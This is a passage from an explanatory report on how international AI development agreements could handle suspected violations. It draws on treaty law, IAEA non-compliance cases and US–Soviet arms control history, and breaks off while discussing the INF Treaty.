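# Escalation procedures for suspected non-compliance with AI development agreements

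## What an escalation procedure is and what international law supplies

An escalation procedure is the part of an international agreement that sets out what the parties do, and in what order, when one suspects another of breaking it. It begins with a concern and can end in suspension, sanctions or a party's withdrawal. Treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and the ozone layer contain such procedures. No binding international agreement limits AI development, so escalation procedures for AI exist only as proposals.

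Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to cap the size of AI training runs. In a training run, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model, using thousands of chips at once, and adjusts the model as it goes. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A and B have set their cap at this figure. They have also promised to declare their large data centres, the buildings that house the chips and their power supply and cooling.

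A's satellites then pick up heat from a large building that B never declared, beside a power station in B. Trade records show more advanced chips going into B than its declared sites could use. A's analysts think a run above the cap is under way in the building and has ten weeks left. But the building might instead hold a weather-forecasting centre or a company's ordinary web servers.

### The six stages

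A now has a concern and sends B a clarification request, a formal question about the building. If the answer does not satisfy A, the next stage is fact-finding, which may include a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at a party's request. A body named in the agreement then decides whether B broke the rules. This decision is the finding of non-compliance. The response that follows may suspend B's rights under the agreement, suspend A's own duties, or impose sanctions. The last stage is withdrawal, A's lawful exit after a notice period. The drafter faces much the same choices at each stage.

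| Stage | Who may start it | Who decides, and by what vote | Deadline to set | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | A alone, or also inspectors and company insiders | A itself, or a secretariat that screens the evidence | Time from A's first sign to its telling B | The matter stays in A's intelligence files |
| Clarification | A, or a secretariat on A's behalf | A alone, or a council by majority, judges B's answer | Days or weeks for B to reply | B's silence ends the matter, or opens the next stage |
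| Fact-finding | A, or the head of an inspectorate | A council must vote for the inspection, or must vote to stop it | Hours or weeks until inspectors enter | Inspectors stay at home under the first rule and go under the second |
| Finding | A by complaint, or inspectors by report | A court, technical panel or political council; by majority or unanimity; with or without B's vote | Time from report to decision | B keeps its good standing, or A gains a right to respond |
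| Response | A, any party, or the council | The finding triggers it, or the council votes again | Start date and review date | A's own duties continue |
| Withdrawal | Any party, or only one that a breach has harmed | The departing state alone, or with the others' consent | Length of notice | The exit takes effect, or lapses |

Drafters can easily neglect the last column. Suppose the text gives B thirty days to explain the building, and B gives no explanation in that time. If the text does not specify what happens next, A has used more than four of its ten weeks and established only that B missed a deadline.

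Voting rules can do similar damage. If there are only two parties and both must agree, B can veto an inspection of its own building. A council of many parties removes that veto if a majority can decide without B, but members that trade with B may prefer to wait. Letting A order an inspection alone is faster, but A could then use that power to look around the laboratories of a rival that has done nothing wrong.

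How fast the procedure must be depends on the response window, which is the time the other parties have to detect a violation and respond while a response can still matter. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) describes this window as the time a country has to act on a secret advance. The paper derives it from the violator's catch-up time and the delay in carrying out a response. In the case of A and B, an inspection in week twelve could still establish the facts, but it could not untrain the model, which B may have copied elsewhere by then.

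### What an AI agreement would limit, and who knows the facts

A cap on training runs is only one possible term. Wasil and colleagues expected an agreement to define two main kinds of violation: unauthorised training runs, which exceed a FLOP threshold or lack a licence, and unauthorised data centres, which exceed a limit on computing capacity or on the networking between chips. They also allowed for rules on training data and training algorithms, which would restrict research itself. Barnett and Scher (2025) go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has also produced a draft agreement. They favour a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until the field can justify confidence that progress may safely resume. They would examine controls on specialised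 chips as one way to enforce it.

Gan uses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, to explain what these terms mean in practice. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause AI development at an agreed level. Each country would declare its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses). Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities.

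Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold much of the evidence, because they run the training, keep the records and employ the people who know what a given set of chips was doing. A can use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, to find a building and estimate its power use, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are calculating. Wasil and colleagues therefore include inspections of developers, with staff interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews, but these need the consent of the state under suspicion. B's government might not know what a company has been running either. An agreement would have to settle whether B is responsible for the company's conduct, and B would need domestic powers to get the facts from the company before its own deadline to reply.

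Once a method has caught a violation, somebody has to deal with it, and Wasil and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Suspension and withdrawal when the text is silent

If A and B signed only the cap and the duty to declare data centres, A would rely on general international law, mainly the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. States that have not joined it may still have the same duties where its rules have become customary law, which develops from consistent state practice.

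Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The second test depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, so a training run slightly above the cap would probably qualify. An undeclared building is a harder case, because the party that failed to declare it can argue that the declaration is just paperwork.

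In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one side allows the other to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. With more parties the rules divide:

- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of such a kind that one party's material breach radically changes every party's position.

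An AI cap probably falls under the last of these rules, because a state that secretly pulls ahead gains an advantage over every other party at once. But suspension, the remedy, frees A to train above the cap without stopping B from doing so. If ten other parties each use the same right, the agreement has in effect ended without a vote. Article 72 also requires states to refrain during a suspension from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption, which arguably include a large new training run.

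Article 60 also applies only if there has been a breach, and A merely suspects one. The Convention does not provide for inspectors or give A a right to enter the building.

Article 65 also sets a timetable. A must notify B in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and must then normally wait at least three months. It may go ahead only if no party objects. The wait can be shorter in "cases of special urgency", and a forbidden training run due to end in ten weeks looks like such a case. But the Convention does not define special urgency, set a minimum period for it or appoint anyone to rule on it. The exception also shortens only the wait. If B objects, as it surely would, the two must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation. If they have not settled within twelve months of the objection, either may start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. Conciliation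 could begin twelve months after A's notice if B objects at once, or about fifteen months after it if B waits until the end of the ordinary notice period. A may also stop complying first and give notice later, in answer to B's complaint, which preserves A's legal argument but does not settle whether A was right.

A state can give notice of ending a treaty too early, as Hungary did in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks on the river. Hungary suspended its share of the works in 1989, partly over ecological fears, and Czechoslovakia prepared a substitute scheme that would divert the river. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)* of 1997, the International Court of Justice held that this notice was premature because Czechoslovakia did not commit a material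 breach until October 1992, when it put the diversion into operation. The Court also held that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by its own earlier conduct, and that the treaty remained in force even though both states had failed to perform it.

State A could face the same problem. If it gives notice while B is still installing chips, B can reply that it has not yet exceeded the cap. But the total crosses the cap only once the run is well advanced, and by then there is little left for a notice to prevent.

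Leaving the treaty altogether may be no easier. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The departing state must also give at least twelve months' notice, and its own cap still binds it during that time. A could not safely plead a change of circumstances either. Article 62 requires a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, and states that negotiated a cap on AI because they feared rapid progress would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen it.

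### Countermeasures

A may also take a countermeasure, which means breaking an obligation to B to make B return to its own obligations. The act would otherwise be unlawful, and the treaty stays in force throughout. The conditions for countermeasures are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN body that codifies international law. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts had already applied several of the conditions.

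A must first call on B to comply, then notify B of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent steps that preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze of assets. The countermeasure must aim to make B comply, not to punish it. It must target only B, be proportionate to the injury, and as far as possible allow A to resume its own duties later. It may not involve force, so A could not bomb the building as a countermeasure. A must stop once B has ceased the violation and repaired the harm.

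Courts judge proportionality roughly. In a 1978 arbitration, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on its flights to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found the American measure not clearly disproportionate, though it was harsher than the French one. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia acted disproportionately by diverting a shared river and taking control of it after Hungary refused to build its part of a joint dam project.

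A's main difficulty is again that it does not know whether B has broken the agreement. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) warned that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the facts. If the building turns out to be a weather centre, A will have broken the law, however reasonable its suspicion was. The obvious countermeasure, a training run of A's own above the cap, is also among the least reversible, since A would keep the finished model after B complied again. Withholding chips that A had promised to supply would be easier to undo. If A had never promised them, it would need no legal excuse to cut them off.

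B could also exploit the rule that A must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal with power to bind both sides. If B finished its training run in week ten, switched off the chips and accepted arbitration in good faith, it could reasonably argue that A must suspend its measures, even though B would still have the model.

States may replace most of these default rules by agreement. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach, and the articles on state responsibility give way to special rules. Members of the World Trade Organization have used that freedom to limit retaliation, and a member must now obtain authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before it retaliates against a trade violation. The drafters of an AI agreement could instead use it to add a right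 to inspect, name a body that decides, and set deadlines of days where the Vienna Convention allows months.

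## How nuclear safeguards turn an inspector's report into a finding, 1957–2011

States have had the most practice with such rules in the nuclear field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, has inspectors who enter nuclear sites and a council of states that can find a violation, but both have almost no deadlines. Its inspections and audits, called safeguards, check that a state does not divert nuclear material from power stations or laboratories to weapons. Most states accept safeguards because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any.

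By 2015 the IAEA's staff had reported eight states to its Board of Governors for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance, but made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, judged that this gave the IAEA more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

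### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure in a single paragraph:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states.
3. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
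4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

If the state has not corrected the violation "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off nuclear assistance or ask for the return of materials and equipment. It may also recommend that the General Conference, where all members sit, suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds majority. As Findlay explains, the drafters had in mind projects that the IAEA would support, and a state that depends on such support has a reason to comply. These penalties take very little from a state that builds its own plants in secret. Heavier sanctions must come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

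Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those present and voting decides on non-compliance. Under the Statute, an accused member keeps its vote, but one vote in 35 rarely changes the outcome.

The Statute uses the word "shall" at each step, so on paper a case moves forward automatically. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, describes a much looser practice. The Director General may try to settle the matter with the state before the Board hears of it, or may brief the Board orally instead of in writing. The Board may then pass a resolution or do nothing, and it has sometimes not reported clear violations to the Security Council. It prefers consensus and votes only when consensus has plainly failed. Its members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

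### Getting into a suspected site

Inspectors get their rights from the safeguards agreement that each NPT state without nuclear weapons concludes with the IAEA, which follows a model text the IAEA issued in 1972. Routine inspections cover agreed points in declared facilities. If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate for its task, it may seek a special inspection, which can extend to other places and records. This is the nearest safeguards equivalent to a challenge inspection, except that the IAEA requests it rather than a rival government.

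The state still has to agree to the extra access. It must consult the IAEA at once, but if it disputes the need for a visit, it can take the question to the Board and then to arbitration. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators have another 30 days to choose a third, so a state could use up about two months before the tribunal is formed.

Two paragraphs of the model text deal with a state that stalls. One of them, paragraph 18, lets the Board decide that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" and demand that the state take it without delay, whether or not arbitration has begun. The Board still cannot force the state to admit inspectors, but a state that refuses such a demand will find it much harder to present its refusal as an ordinary legal disagreement.

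Under paragraph 19, if the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, the Board may report the state to the Security Council without proof that any material has gone to a weapon. This matters because a state that keeps inspectors out also keeps them from the proof. But the paragraph uses "may" where the Statute uses "shall", and the Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, with no limit on how many opportunities are reasonable.

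### How quickly inspectors are supposed to notice

The IAEA does have a timetable for detection. It starts from the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets the frequency of inspections to match. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001 gives these figures:

| Material | Amount at which a bomb becomes possible | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
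|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

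For metal, the goal is already longer than the conversion time, so a state could have its parts ready about three weeks before the month is up. The conversion times leave out transport and weapon assembly, which gives inspectors some extra time. They are also cautious, because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The goals may be longer in a state that the IAEA has cleared of undeclared nuclear activity. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary kept the same amounts and conversion times.

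Inspectors also work with preset error rates. When they plan how much material to measure, they aim for either a 90 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of catching a diversion of a given size, depending on the case. They usually hold the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less, to limit the time spent on innocent bookkeeping errors. Staff class an inconsistency in the records as a discrepancy, or as a possible anomaly if it involves enough material for a bomb. They also class a refusal of access as a possible anomaly.

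But the timetable ends when inspectors notice an anomaly. The IAEA has no comparable goal for how quickly an anomaly should be reported or a report voted on. The timetable also depends on inspectors knowing where the material is, which they did not know in Iraq.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its declared sites and reported no violations, while Iraq was building uranium enrichment equipment at sites it had not declared. Many governments and officials then believed that the IAEA could check only what a state chose to declare, so its inspectors were not looking for undeclared sites.

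The Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council, in resolution 687, ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and accept far wider inspections. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme in early July. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July, 106 days after resolution 687 and 20 days after the shooting. On 15 August the Security Council unanimously condemned Iraq in resolution 707 and widened the inspectors' powers again.

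No later contested case moved as fast, and the conditions were unusual. Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council's permanent members agreed, and the inspectors had photographs. Nearly all the delay came before anyone had a firm suspicion. Counting from the early 1980s, the detection delay (the time from the start of a violation to the first credible sign of it) was most of a decade.

The Board then re-examined the model agreement and concluded that the IAEA already had the right, and the duty, to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections at undeclared sites, a power that North Korea challenged within a year.

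### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not sign a safeguards agreement until 30 January 1992, although the treaty allows only 18 months. When it declared its nuclear material that May, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples that summer and found signs of several separations over several years. North Korea might therefore have had more plutonium than it declared, though the samples could not show how much.

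American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste that could have settled the question. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 25 February the Board, using the wording of paragraph 18, declared access "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea one month to allow it.

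North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had occurred, so it relied on North Korea's refusal as well as on the laboratory evidence. About nine months had passed since the first discrepancies. Most of that time was spent analysing samples and trying to get an explanation, and the Board took only five weeks to move from its demand to its finding.

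The Security Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, which passed by 13 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit inspectors, but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States and said the suspension would last as long as it thought necessary.

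The Board had made its finding, but the inspectors never entered the two sites. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of the reactor's past operation. An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the reactor and the plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors, and put off the full accounting for years. The agreement stopped plutonium production at the known sites while it lasted, which the Board's finding alone had not done.

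The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its withdrawal notice in 1993, and the parties to the NPT have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. On 12 February the IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the Board first found it in non-compliance.

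The IAEA's model agreement keeps safeguards in force only while a state is party to the NPT, so a lawful withdrawal would also end North Korea's safeguards. The country could then use plants and know-how from its years of membership, and inspectors would have no further right to see them. Even a full three-month notice period would have given other governments little time to respond, and if a suspended notice could resume with one day left, they had only that day.

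### Iran, 2002–2006

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. This was not yet evidence of a breach, because the rules Iran followed at the time required it to give the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. During 2003 inspectors learned that Iran had breached its obligations by importing uranium, processing it and testing enrichment machines without reporting any of this.

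By then the dispute was over whether to call Iran's conduct "non-compliance". The United States pressed the IAEA's staff to use the term, expecting that the case would then go to the Security Council under the Statute. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. Findlay recounts that Director General Mohamed ElBaradei consulted the IAEA's lawyers, who advised that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and whether to use the term. They also saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". ElBaradei therefore used "breaches" in his report of 10 November 2003, and the Board repeated his language later that month without making a finding.

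The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, 37 months after the public disclosure of its undeclared nuclear sites. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions. Inspectors took roughly the first 15 months to establish the main facts. The other 22 months went mostly to diplomacy, since the finding rested largely on breaches that the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had reported in 2003.

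Those 22 months had some value. Iran agreed with the three European governments in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and in November 2004 to a wider suspension. The threat of a finding may have led to this partial halt, and the Board made the finding a month after Iran ended the halt by restarting its uranium conversion plant in August 2005. But Iran kept its plants and engineers throughout, so it could resume when it chose.

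Even then the Board left open when it would report Iran to the Security Council. It reported Iran on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions, after Iran had resumed enrichment work at Natanz. That April, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade for the first time. On 31 July, nearly four years after the disclosure, the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against, and demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) dates the IAEA's final assessment of questions about possible weapons work to December 2015.

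### Syria, 2007–2011

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, on 6 September 2007. Israel and the United States had concluded that it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, but neither told the IAEA before the attack. The United States shared its evidence with the IAEA in April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

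Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium that Syria had never declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, refused to let the inspectors return, and kept them away from three other sites that might have been connected. In May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The Council discussed the case in private that July and took no action. Russia and China, which can each veto its resolutions, had voted against the finding.

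The process took 45 months from the bombing, or about 38 from the American briefing. There were two main causes of delay. First, governments with the best evidence did not share it while the building was still standing, when an inspection could have settled the matter quickly. Then the IAEA spent three years asking for voluntary access and did not get it.

The IAEA never asked Syria for a special inspection. An analysis for the Washington Institute argued that the agency should use special inspections when it reaches an impasse, and contrasted Syria with South Korea and Libya, which had opened their sites without one. The IAEA had reason to hesitate, because its one earlier request against a state's will had ended with North Korea announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a second refusal would have forced the Board to act or to show that it would not. But by not asking,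 the IAEA gave up the quickest way to turn Syria's silence into a formal refusal.

Israel's attack had already prevented the reactor from operating, which made the finding less urgent and probably made it easier for members to abstain. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the IAEA could have stopped a working reactor in time.

### South Korea, Egypt and the Board's discretion

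In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Its scientists had also separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. Under its safeguards agreement, South Korea should have reported both experiments, but it had reported neither. It let inspectors see the sites and question the people involved. That November the IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council.

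Egypt's case was similar. Inspectors learned in 2004 that Egyptian scientists had carried out small experiments with undeclared nuclear material, and Egypt supplied the missing information. The Board closed the matter in 2005 after a single written report.

Some specialists would give the Board less discretion than this. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls it essential to be clear about what counts as non-compliance and how the IAEA should deal with it. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that the word "shall" in the Statute makes reporting to the Security Council compulsory, and VCDNP (2022), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reads the Statute the same way. On this view, the Board turned a legal question into a political one. South Korea was an American ally, and its case came before the Board while the United States wanted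 Iran referred to the Security Council. Governments have less reason to fear a report if they expect their allies to protect them.

The voting record lends some support to this. Votes for a finding fell from 28 in North Korea's case to 22 in Iran's and 17 in Syria's, while abstentions rose from 4 to 12 and then dipped to 11. Findlay sees the decline as evidence of a growing split between Western and non-aligned governments. But he also points out that later cases were technically harder, the data were more ambiguous, and accused states had begun to support one another. A government that abstained on Syria might simply have doubted the evidence.

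In his 2015 study, Findlay argues that no definition would settle the marginal cases, and that the Board needs discretion to treat a careless laboratory differently from a weapons programme. He approves of leaving it to the Board to declare "non-compliance", because inspectors who avoid political verdicts can keep their reputation for neutrality. There is also a practical reason for leniency, since a government that discovered an old experiment in its own files would have good reason to keep quiet if every admission led to the Security Council.

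That argument is persuasive for South Korea, but it does not explain the Board's record as a whole. In 1992, Romania's new government voluntarily disclosed that the old regime had separated a small amount of plutonium. In December 2003, Libya gave up its weapons programme and opened it to inspectors. Both states cooperated, but the Board still found them in non-compliance and reported them to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council took no action. Libya's programme was far more serious than South Korea's experiments, but Romania's violation was about the same size as South Korea's. So neither cooperation nor scale explains why the Board found some states in non-compliance and not others.

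The cases of Romania and Libya also weaken the claim that a finding must lead to punishment. The Board could have recorded South Korea's violation in the same way and asked for nothing further. It also still has wide discretion over what follows a finding. According to The Express Tribune (2026), it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council over a finding it had made fifteen months earlier. An agreement that required its council to record any admitted breach by a fixed date, and left only the response to a vote, would keep most of the room for correction that Findlay wants. It would help less in a case like Syria's, where the accused state admitted nothing and the inspectors could not get back in.

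## Consultation, suspension and withdrawal in American–Russian arms treaties, 1972–2026

The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the IAEA, but neither let an outside body judge its compliance with their arms treaties. Each side monitored the other, raised its doubts in a joint commission, and decided for itself whether the other had broken the rules. If talks failed, it could respond under general international law or withdraw from the treaty. Two governments that lead in AI and trust no outside judge might well choose the same design.

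### The Standing Consultative Commission

The design dates from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969. According to a White House paper in the Ford Presidential Library, the American side proposed a forum for compliance questions in the second week. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) records that both governments thought a permanent two-party body would be useful. In May 1972 they signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The treaty responded to a fear that a country protected by such defences might risk striking first.

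Article XIII of the ABM Treaty (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) provided for a Standing Consultative Commission. Each government sent a commissioner and a delegation at least twice a year to discuss doubts about compliance, work out how to dismantle old weapons and consider changes to the treaty. They met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The Commission had no inspectors and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) points out, could not impose sanctions. It also could not find a side non-compliant without that side's agreement, so it handled clarification and left the later stages to the two governments.

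Each side relied on its national technical means, mainly satellites, to monitor the other. Under Article XII, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Hiding a launcher under a cover could therefore break the treaty even if the launcher was legal. Most such promises are bilateral. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and counted ten non-interference clauses, all in bilateral treaties. Their count leaves out a similar promise in the multilateral Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990. They expect that states will also do some monitoring of AI computing themselves, and suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should protect that monitoring too.

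The Commission worked best on small matters. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw Soviet crews using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in flight, which looked like a forbidden test. It raised the matter in the Commission, and the activity soon stopped. In 1976 the Soviet delegation admitted that its side had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. It gave a new date, agreed to hold back new missile submarines from sea trials until the work was done, and kept both promises. One Soviet complaint concerned the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction, and the United States made them smaller.

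Privacy made these settlements easier because a government could correct a mistake without first admitting it publicly. The two sides reviewed the ABM Treaty in the Commission in 1977 and agreed that the treaty had operated effectively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty and its history. But the Commission depended on both governments wanting to use it. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes it as particularly active under President Carter and much less active in President Reagan's first term, when public charges of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

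### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large inland radar could help guide interceptors, and it takes years to build, so it might be the first sign of a forbidden nationwide missile defence.

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it had been under construction for several years, and American analysts thought the Soviet Union must have planned it at least five years before that. The site was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, and the antenna pointed northeast across Soviet territory. The United States called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious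 ABM Violation*, a 1985 press report.

Both sides agreed that the radar existed. The Soviet delegation said that it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed large radars anywhere for that purpose. The United States could not prove the radar's purpose with photographs, but it could show where the radar was and which way its antenna faced. Presenting this evidence revealed little about how the United States gathered intelligence, because the Soviet Union already knew that American satellites passed overhead.

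The Commission could not resolve the dispute over the Soviet explanation. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the US State Department has published, that extensive exchanges there had failed to correct Soviet violations. On 24 December 1986, the Soviet arms control official Vitaly Katayev conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans had heard numerous explanations about space tracking and disputed them. George Washington University has published the note.

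The Soviet position then moved in stages:

- In October 1987 the Soviet Union halted construction.
- In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. It still denied a violation, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.
- In October 1988 it proposed to turn the site into an international centre for space research. The United States refused.
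- In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty.

The admission came six years and three months after the detection. The United States had never suspended the ABM Treaty over the radar. It kept that option open while a Pentagon-led group studied "appropriate and proportionate responses", and it used other agreements as leverage. In May 1986, citing unresolved violations, Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons. The United States later refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

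The pressure worked, but a new Soviet leadership that wanted agreements and had begun to admit past mistakes made success much easier. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, a diplomat said the quarrel had become a matter of "face", with Washington as determined to extract an admission as Moscow was to avoid one.

Six years of talks was fast enough only because the radar was useless until it was finished, and the other side could see the construction and object to it long before then. Talks that slow would be useless against a training run that ends within weeks.

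### The end of the INF Treaty, 2014–2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The right to inspect ended in 2001, so the United States could not send inspectors under the treaty when it later began to suspect that a new Russian cruise missile violated it.

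American officials raised the matter with Russia from 2013, and in July 2014 the United States publicly concluded that Russia had violated the treaty. The treaty named no body to make a finding, so this was one government's judgement. The US State Department (2018) lists five later meetings of technical experts, in September 2014, April 2015, November 2016, December 2017 and June 2018. Two of these were sessions of the Special Verification Commission, the INF Treaty's equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission. At the 2016 session both sides raised their concerns but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia had its own complaints, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles.

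The central dispute was over the missile's range. The United States said the 9M729 flew further than 500 kilometres, and Russia said it did not. A photograph cannot establish a missile's range, so the proof had to come from tracking data from test flights. If the United States had published that data, Russia would have learned how it was collected and how to hide the next test.

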